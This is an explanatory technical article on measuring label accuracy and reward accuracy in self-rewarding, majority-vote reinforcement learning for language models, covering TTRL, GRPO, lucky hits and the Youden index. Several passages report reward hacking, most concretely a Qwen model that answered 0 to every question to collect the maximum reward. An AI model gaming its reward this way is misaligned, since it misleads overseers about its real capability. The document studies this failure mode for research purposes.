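# Measuring the accuracy of rewards and pseudo-labels in self-rewarding training

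## Self-rewarding training and the need to check its rewards

Self-rewarding training is a form of reinforcement learning for language models in which the rewards come from the model's own outputs or judgements rather than from known answers. The model answers a question several times, a rule turns those answers into scores, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the correct answers aren't supplied, some scores will be wrong. Researchers can measure how many by comparing the rewards with correct answers withheld from training. Most of the published evidence comes from small open models doing mathematical reasoning, where a program can easily match a final answer against a reference.

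Self-rewarding training grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, introduced that name for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model, the neural network that scored responses in earlier methods. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the R1-Zero model this way. A rule checked mathematical answers given in a fixed format, and a compiler ran generated code against test cases. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer, avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking when using them, in which a model learns to raise its reward without getting better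 at the task.

RLVR needs reference answers, which are expensive to produce and may not exist for hard enough questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue that superhuman performance will require training on problems whose solutions even humans may not know. They and another group independently arrived at the same substitute for reference answers, a majority vote among the model's own answers.

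### One step of test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, named their version test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on the questions of a test while withholding the answers. A training step begins with one question, to which the model samples 64 responses. Each response is called a rollout. A program extracts the final answer from every rollout and counts how often each answer occurs. The most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct. A rollout whose answer matches the pseudo-label receives a reward of 1 and any other rollout receives 0. This is the proxy reward, so called because it stands in for the reward that an answer key would have given. If $a_i$ is the answer of rollout $i$ and $N$ rollouts vote, then

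$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a].$$

To save computation, Zuo and colleagues vote with all 64 rollouts but train on only 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues use 32 for both. They also exclude rollouts without a readable answer from the vote, and drop the question if no rollout has one.

The rewards then go to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did relative to the others for the same question. For a group of $G$ rollouts,

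$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The model's parameters $\theta$ move so as to increase

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

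Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping limits how much changing this ratio can increase the objective on a single batch, and the last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes moving away from a reference model.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 7, but eight rollouts give 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9 and 30, and the pseudo-label is 12. Four rollouts receive a reward of 1 and four receive 0, so the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes 12 more likely and penalizes the two correct rollouts as much as the ones that gave 9 and 30. With the true answer as the label, the two rollouts that gave 7 would have advantages of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58.

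More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the group receives a reward of 1, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each unrewarded one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If an answer wins the vote with only 4 of 32 rollouts, each of those 4 therefore has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 when half the group agrees. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises dividing by the standard deviation for a related reason, which is that it weights questions differently in the objective depending on their difficulty. If all the rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question contributes only the penalty term to the update.

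After the update, the cycle repeats with votes taken from the updated model's answers. This worked well on several tests in experiments by Zuo and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 without access to the correct answers.

### Confidence and judgement as rewards

A vote is one of three common sources of self-assigned reward. Another is the model's confidence, which needs neither a second rollout for comparison nor an extracted answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a quantity called self-certainty as the only reward. As *No Free Lunch* (2025) sets out the formula, for a response $y$ to a question $x$ it is

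$$r(x,y)=\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

the average distance between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and the model's distribution for the next token. The reward is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. Other versions reward low entropy or the probability of the whole response. No pseudo-label exists in any of these methods, so a check has to compare the scores themselves with correctness.

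The model can also act as a judge, grading a response or choosing the better of two. This suits tasks such as writing advice, where no two good answers are identical and a vote is meaningless. Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the name "self-rewarding language models" for such a system, which they trained to follow open-ended instructions. Training with a model judge is not always self-rewarding. *JURY-RL* (2026) separates signals internal to the model from the verdicts of a powerful external model. An external judge also removes the need for human labels, but it does not share the trained model's errors to the same extent. DeepSeek's practice lies between the two. For general tasks, it had its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised, and trained a reward model on the averaged preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training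 against that kind of reward could lead to reward hacking.

### Why the training reward cannot certify itself

Every training run logs its average reward, which usually rises. With a majority-vote reward, if the same rollouts are used for voting and training, the average reward for a question is the fraction of its rollouts that gave the most frequent answer, called the majority share. In the invented case, the majority share is 0.5 whether the true answer is 12, 7 or something no rollout gave. If training continued until all eight rollouts answered 12, the average reward would rise to 1 while the share of correct rollouts fell from a quarter to zero.

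He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived this movement mathematically. Let the majority answer have probability $p$ under the current model, and let $\beta$ again be the weight of the penalty, here measured from that model. If the reward stayed fixed and training ran to its optimum, the probability would become

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

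With $\beta=1$, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.73. The expression does not depend on the true answer. A real update goes only part of the way, but repeated updates bring the probability to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update strengthens it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same limit by a separate argument and concludes that reward hacking follows whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong. Both results apply to one question at a time, so they do not show what happens when thousands of questions change the same parameters.

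The end state occurs in practice. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards for 846 steps. One question asked for the mass of sucrose in a solution and another for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's working contained the right results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.0, the maximum. Shafayat and colleagues explain that training can favour a policy like this because giving an identical response to every question earns the maximum reward and may be easier to learn than mathematics.

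Larger votes only partly protect against wrong pseudo-labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be incorrect, or a limited sample may elect an answer other than the most probable one. More rollouts correct the sampling error, but when the most probable answer is wrong, they make the vote more likely to select it. Adding a verifier does not help much either if the verifier learned from the votes. *TRUER* (2026) makes this objection to methods that train generation and verification together, since the verifier can learn an incorrect consensus and then appear to confirm it.

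The reward can also rise while the model is improving. In the experiments of He and colleagues, training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on true answers, and the reward was rising then too. Because the reward curve looks much the same whether training is helping or harming the model, a check from outside the training loop is needed to tell which is happening.

### Pseudo-labels before language models

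The problem is older than language-model training. He et al. trace confidence rewards back to classification, where high-confidence pseudo-labelling, which they credit to Lee (2013), was an established technique. Lee trained a neural network simultaneously on a small set of labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, he used the class to which the network gave the highest probability as if it were the true label.

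The weakness of this procedure became known as confirmation bias. A network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 trains on the label 9, becomes more confident in it, and is then less likely to correct the mistake. Arazo and colleagues studied the effect in deep networks in 2020. *JURY-RL* uses a similar term, self-confirmation bias, for language models that reward themselves.

Lee's network trained on some true labels, whereas TTRL uses none. However, a wrong pseudo-label does damage less uniformly in reinforcement learning than in classification, because a rollout with a wrong answer that differs from the pseudo-label still correctly receives a reward of 0. Early in one run on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues could compute these figures because the competition's answers are available. They used the answers only for measurement, much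 as researchers in image classification hide the labels of a labelled dataset to see how many pseudo-labels are correct.

### Correct rewards, better models and rising rewards

Self-rewarding training raises three questions, each with its own measurement: whether the rewards are correct, whether the model is improving, and whether the training reward is going up. Accounts of this training often treat them as one question.

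Reward correctness is measured on the training questions at a given point in training. This requires reference labels, which are answers assumed to be correct and not used in training. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose pseudo-label matches the reference label. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose proxy reward matches the reward the reference label would have given. Model improvement is measured by the score on test questions, preferably ones outside the training set, and this also requires known answers. The training reward is popular because it doesn't require known answers, but this also limits it.

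In the sucrose example, wrong answers received the maximum reward. A model can still improve when many of its pseudo-labels are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) examined 76 questions that the majority answer got wrong in the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. By their first-order estimate, the update from majority-vote rewards still raised the expected true reward on 82% of these questions, because the other questions in the batch largely determined how the shared parameters changed. A model can also learn nothing from perfectly accurate rewards. If every rollout for every question gives the correct answer, label accuracy and reward accuracy are both 100%, but all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change.

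Measuring the accuracy of the rewards is useful even when a test score is available, because a falling score does not identify its cause. Zuo and colleagues had runs on AIME 2024 that failed because of an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size. An engineer who saw only the test score could not have told these runs from ones whose pseudo-labels had become inaccurate. A small labelled validation set is still a sensible precaution for deciding when to stop training, as Shafayat and colleagues recommend.

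## Computing label accuracy and reward accuracy

Label accuracy is a count over questions, and reward accuracy is a count over rollouts. Suppose researchers hold reference labels for $M$ questions and the model produced $N$ rollouts for each. Let $a_{ij}$ be the answer in rollout $j$ to question $i$, $\hat a_i$ the pseudo-label and $a_i^*$ the reference label. The proxy reward is $r_{ij}=\mathbf 1[a_{ij}=\hat a_i]$, and the reward that the reference label would have given is $r^*_{ij}=\mathbf 1[a_{ij}=a_i^*]$. He and colleagues define the two measures as

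$$\text{label accuracy}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat a_i=a_i^*],\qquad \text{reward accuracy}=\frac1{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[r_{ij}=r^*_{ij}].$$

A separate script can compute label accuracy and reward accuracy from an ordinary training log if the log records the question, training step, extracted answer and reward for every rollout, and the pseudo-label for every question. The script looks up each question's reference label and checks whether the pseudo-label equals it. It then works out the reward that each rollout would have received under the reference label, and counts the rollouts for which this matches the logged reward. A log that holds only the pseudo-labels is not enough to compute reward accuracy.

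Suppose a model produces ten rollouts for a question whose true answer is 7. Four rollouts give 5, two give 7, and the other four give 8, 9, 11 and 30. The pseudo-label is 5, so label accuracy on this question is 0. The four rollouts that gave 5 received a reward of 1 but should have received 0. The two that gave 7 received 0 but should have received 1. The other four correctly received 0. Four of the ten rewards are therefore correct, so reward accuracy is 0.4.

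Now suppose that two rollouts give 5, one gives 7 and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The pseudo-label is still 5 and label accuracy is still 0, but only three rewards are wrong, so reward accuracy rises to 0.7. If all ten rollouts give 5, every reward is wrong and reward accuracy is 0. The pseudo-label is the same wrong answer each time, so reward accuracy differs only because of how widely the rollouts scatter.

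### How the two measures are related

The examples follow a simple rule. Let $m_i$ be the majority share for question $i$, and let $c_i$ be the correct share, the fraction of its rollouts that gave the reference answer. If the pseudo-label is right, the proxy reward and the true reward are the same function of the answer, so every reward is right. If the pseudo-label is wrong, a rollout can match the pseudo-label, match the reference label or match neither. A match with the pseudo-label earns an undeserved 1, which accounts for a fraction $m_i$ of the rollouts. A match with the reference label earns an undeserved 0, which accounts for a fraction $c_i$. Rollouts that match neither correctly receive 0. Reward accuracy on the question is therefore

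$$\text{reward accuracy}_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\hat a_i=a_i^*,\\ 1-m_i-c_i & \text{if }\hat a_i\neq a_i^*.\end{cases}$$

In the first example this gives $1-0.4-0.2=0.4$. Over many questions, with $\bar m$ and $\bar c$ as the average shares on the questions whose pseudo-labels are wrong,

$$\text{reward accuracy}=\text{label accuracy}+(1-\text{label accuracy})(1-\bar m-\bar c).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so reward accuracy is never below label accuracy. The two are equal only if every rollout on a wrongly labelled question gives either the label or the correct answer. For instance, eight 5s and two 7s give a reward accuracy of 0, just as ten 5s do.

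The rule also gives a lower bound on reward accuracy that doesn't require reference labels. The winning answer has at least as many votes as the correct one, so $c_i\le m_i$, and reward accuracy on a wrongly labelled question lies between $1-2m_i$ and $1-m_i$. If the majority share averages 10% across the questions, reward accuracy is at least 80% even if every pseudo-label is wrong.

He et al. compare the average proxy reward with the average true reward and treat a widening gap as a sign of reward hacking. This gap does not measure reward accuracy, because undeserved 1s and undeserved 0s cancel in the averages. On a wrongly labelled question, the gap is $m_i-c_i$, whereas the share of wrong rewards is $m_i+c_i$. For example, suppose the correct answer is 7, five rollouts give 5, five give 7, and the tie goes to 5. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero, but all ten rewards are wrong.

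### The lucky hit

Zuo and colleagues use the term "lucky hit" for a wrong answer that correctly receives a reward of 0 even though the pseudo-label is wrong. The answers 8, 9, 11 and 30 in the first example are lucky hits.

Zuo and colleagues introduced the term to explain why their method worked on AIME 2024, where the votes were often wrong. The label accuracy of 37% and reward accuracy of 92% mentioned earlier come from the start of a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when the model's most frequent answer received an average of only 16.6% of the 64 votes, or between 10 and 11. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a label accuracy of 37% probably means that 11 pseudo-labels were right, and each question counts for more than 3 percentage points. Final scores on the benchmark are just as coarse. Three repeat runs that Zuo and colleagues report alongside their code scored 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, a difference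 of one question.

Assuming the three figures describe the same rollouts, the identity helps to interpret the 92% reward accuracy. With a majority share of 16.6%, reward accuracy had to be at least 67% even if every pseudo-label had been wrong. All the wrong rewards, 8% of the total, were on the 63% of questions with wrong pseudo-labels, so about 13% of the rewards on those questions were wrong. This is consistent with Zuo and colleagues' explanation that the model's wrong answers were widely scattered.

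The same figures are less reassuring for the rewards of 1 alone, which went to 16.6% of rollouts. Wrong answers that received a 1 account for at least half of all wrong rewards, because $m_i\ge c_i$, and at most all of them. They therefore make up between 4% and 8% of rollouts, or between about a quarter and a half of the rewards of 1. Lucky hits are always rewards of 0, and they are common when few rollouts are correct. The Youden index corrects for this base-rate effect.

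*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports the same effect and calls it "lucky reward". It concerns in-context reinforcement learning, in which feedback enters the model's prompt instead of changing its parameters. Label accuracy was 16.56% and reward accuracy 71.71% on AIME 2024, and 20.00% and 73.33% on AIME 2025. If the answers used for voting were also the ones that received rewards, about a third of the rewards on wrongly labelled questions were wrong, compared with 13% in the TTRL run. The model in *TR-ICRL* had fewer correct pseudo-labels, and its wrong votes were also more concentrated.

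Zuo and colleagues argue that the worse a model performs, the more mistakes it makes and the more accurate its rewards become. This is true only while the mistakes differ from one another. A model that makes the same mistake in all ten rollouts has a reward accuracy of 0, however weak it is. Zuo and colleagues' own run may show this limit, since reward accuracy later fell from 92%, though it stayed above 75%, while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%. In the extreme case, which He and colleagues observed, reward accuracy was below 1%. By the identity, this requires nearly every pseudo-label to be wrong and almost no rollout to give a third answer.

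He and colleagues also describe the lucky hit incorrectly in one place. After giving the formula for reward accuracy, they illustrate it with a case where the majority vote is wrong and a minority response is correct, and write that this response "still receives the appropriate (zero) pseudo-reward". By their own formula, the proxy reward is 0 and the true reward is 1, so the reward is wrong. This is one of the more harmful reward errors, because the update makes a correct response less likely. In a true lucky hit, the minority response is also wrong, so a reward of 0 is correct.

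The slip is in the explanation, not the formula, but a programmer who followed the explanation would compute the wrong reward accuracy. In the first ten-rollout example, they would count the two 7s as right and get 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the example is a convenient test for new logging code.

### Choices that change the result

Even with the correct formula, two teams can compute different accuracies from the same run, mainly because they handle unreadable and tied answers differently, compare answers differently, or include different rollouts and questions. A good general rule is to use the pseudo-labels and proxy rewards exactly as training used them, and to put any extra care into the reference labels.

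#### Unreadable answers

Some rollouts contain no answer that the program can extract. The pseudo-code that Zuo and colleagues published counts whatever the extractor returns, so if the extractor returns the same empty value for every failure, "no answer" can win the vote. Suppose extraction fails for four of ten rollouts, three give the correct answer, 7, and three give different wrong answers. If the failures count as votes, the pseudo-label is empty, label accuracy is 0 and reward accuracy is 0.3. If they are excluded, as in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, the pseudo-label is 7 and both accuracies are 1. These are different training rules, so the script has to use the same one as the run.

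After the vote, reward accuracy still depends on whether the script counts unreadable rollouts. An unreadable rollout has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0, so including it adds a correct reward. Suppose the true answer is 7 and there are three 5s, two 7s and five unreadable rollouts. If unreadable rollouts don't vote, the label is 5, and reward accuracy is 0.5 with them included and 0 without them. Including them reflects training more faithfully when they take part in the update, but the log should then show their share separately.

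That share can change a lot during training. Zuo and colleagues limited most models to 3,072 tokens per response. On the easiest level of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 afterwards. The first average is so close to the limit that many of the early responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Reward accuracy can therefore change because responses get shorter, even if the votes are no better or worse.

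Leaving out unreadable rollouts also makes reward accuracy depend on the averaging method. Suppose one question has ten readable rollouts with correct rewards and another has two readable rollouts with wrong ones. Averaging the two questions' accuracies gives 0.5, but pooling the rollouts gives 0.83. The two methods give the same result in He and colleagues' formula because every question has the same number of rollouts.

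#### Ties

Two answers can tie for the most votes, especially when there are few rollouts or the answers are scattered. The pseudo-code from Zuo and colleagues uses Python's standard counter, which lists tied answers in the order they first appear, so the winner depends on the order of the rollouts. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and two rollouts give 5, two give 7 and six give other answers, all different. Label accuracy is 0 and reward accuracy is 0.6 if a 5 comes first, but both are 1 if a 7 comes first.

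Either result correctly describes a run in which that answer won. Repeating the vote later on a log in a different order is a mistake, because it can produce a pseudo-label that training never used. Counting a tie as correct whenever one of the tied answers is correct also overstates accuracy.

#### Equivalent forms of an answer

A program that compares text treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Suppose the true answer is 1/2, and ten rollouts give "1/2" three times, "0.5" three times and "2" four times. If training compares text, the vote splits and "2" wins. Label accuracy is 0. Reward accuracy depends on how the script compares each rollout with the reference label:

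- If the script also compares text, the rollouts that gave "0.5" appear to deserve their reward of 0, and reward accuracy is 0.3.
- If the script compares values, those rollouts deserved 1, so all ten rewards are wrong and reward accuracy is 0.
- If the script merges equivalent forms and repeats the vote, 1/2 wins with six votes and both accuracies are 1.

The second figure is the right one. The third describes a better training run than the one that took place.

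Inconsistent matching can also break the rule that reward accuracy is never below label accuracy. If five rollouts answer "1/2", three answer "0.5" and two answer "2", the text vote picks "1/2", which is correct, so label accuracy is 1. But the three "0.5" rollouts receive a reward of 0 instead of 1, so reward accuracy is only 0.7. If a log shows reward accuracy below label accuracy on the same rollouts, the likely cause is a mismatch between the two comparison rules. AIME is less prone to this problem because its answers are all whole numbers, while algebraic expressions need a more capable comparison program.

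#### Before or after downsampling

When training uses only 32 of the 64 rollouts that voted, reward accuracy can be measured on either set, and Zuo and colleagues do not specify which in their definition. Using all 64 gives a more precise estimate for each question, while using the 32 measures the accuracy of the rewards used in the update. The identity also holds for the 32 if $m_i$ is the share of those 32 that gave the pseudo-label.

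If the selection is random, the choice makes little difference on average. If 30% of the 64 rewards for a question are wrong, a random half will typically have between 24% and 36% wrong. Averaged over 30 such questions, the typical difference shrinks to about one percentage point. A selection that favours some answers can shift the result by much more.

Repeating the vote with only the 32 is a mistake in either case, because sampling error can produce different pseudo-labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls this error finite-rollout variation. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and scattered answers otherwise. The correct answer beats that wrong answer in about 30% of votes among 8 answers, but in about 17% of votes among 64.

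He and colleagues used majority votes over 64 answers to select 32 training questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong, then trained with votes over 8 answers. At a few early steps, the 8-answer majority matched the reference label on one or two questions. Label accuracy therefore differed between selection and training even though the questions were the same, so it should be reported with the number of votes.

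Benchmark scores can also differ from the accuracy of the labels used in training. Zuo and colleagues list label accuracy as equivalent to "maj@n", the usual name for the accuracy of a majority vote among $n$ responses. However, their main evaluations used 16 responses for most models, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (higher temperatures make sampling more random). When training Qwen2.5-Math models, they sampled 64 responses at a temperature of 1.0. A majority-vote score from the evaluation would therefore only approximate the accuracy of the training labels.

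#### Coverage

Some methods don't train on every question they sample. Coverage is the share of sampled questions that the accuracy figure includes, and a change in coverage can change the figure even when the pseudo-labels stay the same. Suppose 60 of 100 pseudo-labels are right and a filter removes 25 questions with wrong ones. Label accuracy rises from 60% to 80% (60 of 75). The filter has improved the training data, but the model's votes are as accurate as before.

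*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind. At each step, it skips updates on up to a quarter of the questions, choosing ones where the model appears to have settled on a wrong answer. The program still records votes for the skipped questions, so engineers can compute label accuracy with and without them. If only the filtered figure is available, coverage still limits the possible range of the full figure. For example, an accuracy of 80% at 75% coverage means that between 60% and 85% of all the pseudo-labels were right, depending on how many of the removed ones were right.

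Lin and colleagues' method also changes the rewards. It multiplies some by a weight between 0.1 and 1, and gives a small positive reward to minority answers with enough votes. A reward of 0.6 equals neither 0 nor 1, so an exact equality test would count it as wrong even when the answer is correct. Measuring accuracy on the original 0-or-1 rewards keeps the result comparable with other runs but leaves out the effect of these changes.

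### Different names for the same quantities

The names of these measures are not standard, so published figures need a further check. The table shows the terms used in three of the papers.

| Quantity | Zuo and colleagues | He and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions whose pseudo-label is right | label accuracy, maj@n | label accuracy | match rate (in the introduction) |
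| Share of rollouts giving the most frequent answer | majority ratio | majority voting reward | match rate (in the analysis and method) |
| Share of rollouts giving the reference answer | ground-truth ratio | ground truth reward | label accuracy |

Zuo and colleagues also use "rollout" for the whole group of responses to a question, so their "frequency within a rollout" means frequency within that group.

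The two meanings of "match rate" are especially easy to confuse. Only the one in the introduction of Lin and colleagues requires reference labels. If all the rollouts agree on wrong answers, that match rate is 0, while the one in their method is 1.

Because they use "label accuracy" to mean the correct share, a drop in it doesn't always mean that a pseudo-label became wrong. They classify a question as degraded if, among other conditions, its correct share starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 percentage points. A question that goes from 90% correct responses to 55% meets this definition, but the correct answer still has more than half of the votes, so the pseudo-label and every reward are still right. The number of degraded questions can therefore differ from the number of pseudo-labels that went from right to wrong.

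He and colleagues also use "label accuracy" in two senses that don't involve a vote. For confidence-based rewards, which have no pseudo-label, it is the share of questions on which the most confident response is correct. In an experiment that trains on one question at a time, "test label accuracy" is whether the model answers another question correctly in a single response, always choosing the most probable next token. Their comparison of five reward methods plots label accuracy for each, but the majority-vote curve shows how often the group's answer is right, while the other four show how often one selected response is right. A gap between the majority-vote curve and the others can therefore reflect the different definitions as well as the quality of the rewards.

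## Choosing a measure that reflects what the model learns

High reward accuracy does not guarantee a useful update. If 13% of a model's rollouts are correct and a faulty program gives every rollout a reward of 0, reward accuracy is 87%, because 0 is the right reward for every incorrect rollout. But the model learns nothing, because equal rewards produce advantages of zero.

### Correcting for the base rate

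In Zuo and colleagues' run, rewards based on the majority vote were 92% accurate. The model scored 12.9% before training, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate. The majority vote improved on that by only about 5 percentage points. This comparison is approximate because the evaluation used a lower sampling temperature than training did.

If the other figures from the run all describe the same rollouts, they give a range for the share of rollouts that were correct at the training temperature. Let $F$ be the share of rollouts that were wrong but received a reward of 1, which the previous section put between 4% and 8%. Since 16.6% of rollouts received a 1, those that were correct and received a 1 make up $16.6\%-F$. In total, 8% of rollouts received the wrong reward, so those that were correct but received a 0 make up $8\%-F$. The correct share is therefore $24.6\%-2F$,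 or between 8.6% and 16.6%. Giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been between 83.4% and 91.4% accurate, so the vote was more accurate by between 0.6 and 8.6 points.

The baseline also moves during training. If $c$ is the correct share, the all-zero reward has an accuracy of $1-c$, which falls as the model improves. A simple correction, for $c$ below one half, divides the improvement over this baseline by the largest improvement possible:

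$$\frac{\text{reward accuracy}-(1-c)}{c}.$$

At the start of the run, the corrected figure was about 38% (4.9 points out of a possible 12.9). Reward accuracy later fell but stayed above 75%. If it had been 75% when the model reached its final score of 40.2%, the corrected figure would again have been 38% (15.2 points out of 40.2). A change in the base rate can therefore account for an entire fall from 92% to 75%.

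### Error rates and the Youden index

Another way to remove the base rate is to count errors separately for correct and incorrect rollouts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect rollouts that receive a reward of 1. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct rollouts that receive 0. The Youden index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, combines them:

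$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

Youden's $J$ is the rate at which correct rollouts receive a reward minus the rate at which incorrect ones do. Perfect rewards have $J=1$. $J$ is 0 if correct and incorrect rollouts are equally likely to receive a reward, and negative if incorrect ones are more likely to. A reward that is zero for every rollout has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1, so its $J$ is 0 however rare the correct rollouts are.

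$J$ also has a direct connection to the update. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a checker as a noisy channel that flips the true reward $r^*$ at random, at one rate for correct rollouts and another for incorrect ones. The expected value of the observed reward $r$ is then

$$\mathbb E[r\mid r^*]=\text{FPR}+J\,r^*.$$

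GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant FPR and leaves $J$ times the difference between a rollout's true reward and the group's true average. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2, so $J=0.7$. The expected rewards are 0.8 for a correct rollout and 0.1 for an incorrect one, with an average of 0.275. Subtracting the average gives +0.525 and −0.175. True rewards would give +0.75 and −0.25, so the noisy values are 0.7 times as large.

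This result assumes that error rates are the same for every question and response, and that the chance of a reward flipping depends only on whether the response is correct. Cai and colleagues point out that real checkers can violate both assumptions, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so $J$ is not the only factor, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate the effect. For large groups, the expected advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of an incorrect one by

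$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=\text{FPR}+J\,c,$$

where $q$ is the expected share of rollouts that receive a reward.

Two sets of rewards with the same $J$ can differ in usefulness because their $\sigma$ differs. Suppose 10% of rollouts are correct. With true rewards, the difference in expected advantage is 3.33. If half the correct rollouts lose their reward and no incorrect ones gain one, $J$ is 0.5 and the difference is 2.29. If half the incorrect rollouts gain a reward and no correct ones lose theirs, $J$ is still 0.5 but the difference is only 1.01, because rewarded incorrect rollouts outnumber rewarded correct ones by more than four to one. Reward accuracy is 95% in the first case and 55% in the second. Both error rates are therefore worth reporting alongside $J$ when correct rollouts are rare.

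### What happens when researchers add noise to the rewards

Rad and colleagues turned their formula into a prediction about training. They simplified a question to a choice between correct and incorrect responses and derived how the correct share changes over time, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2.$$

When the correct share $c$ is between 0 and 1, every factor except $J$ is positive, so $c$ rises towards 1 if $J$ is positive, falls towards 0 if $J$ is negative, and does not change systematically if $J=0$. If no rollout is ever correct, $c$ stays at 0 whatever the rewards are.

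To test this, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks for two epochs, with artificial errors added to the rewards. They plotted the average over several runs with 95% confidence intervals. Performance improved when $J$ was positive and deteriorated when it was negative, even on validation problems outside the training set.

The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that when $J$ is above 0, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the outcome. Rad and colleagues estimate that $J=0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Their equation implies a longer delay near the end of training, when few responses are wrong. By that equation, when both error rates are 25% (so $J=0.5$), cutting the incorrect share from 50% to 1% takes nearly five times as many steps as with true rewards. If there are any false negatives, the incorrect share eventually shrinks in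 proportion to $1/t$ rather than $1/t^2$.

A run with a fixed budget can end well before training with noisy rewards catches up with training on true rewards. In results from Rad and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, training with true rewards reached 20.8, while training at $J=0.3$ reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The formula predicts this order for a task on which most responses are wrong, although the difference between the two noisy results is small. Gupta and Joshi add that with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, training settles at a level that depends on $J$, so more steps may not close the gap.

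#### Flipping whole groups of rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran more detailed experiments for *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and evaluated it on another 90. Each problem has three unit tests, and a rollout's reward is the fraction it passes. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for all its rollouts together with probability $p$.

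Reversing all of a group's rewards flips the sign of every advantage in the group. If $A$ is the vector of true advantages, the model trains on $A$ with probability $1-p$ and on $-A$ with probability $p$. The average is $(1-2p)A$, and since both error rates equal $p$, the factor $1-2p$ is $J$. Each update is as large as it would be with true rewards, but the average is smaller because the reversed updates partly cancel the correct ones.

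The model tolerated a lot of this noise. The untrained model scored 0.487. The table shows the average score at two fixed points late in training. The runs with noise used four to six random seeds, and the clean runs used four.

| Share of groups reversed | $J$ | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
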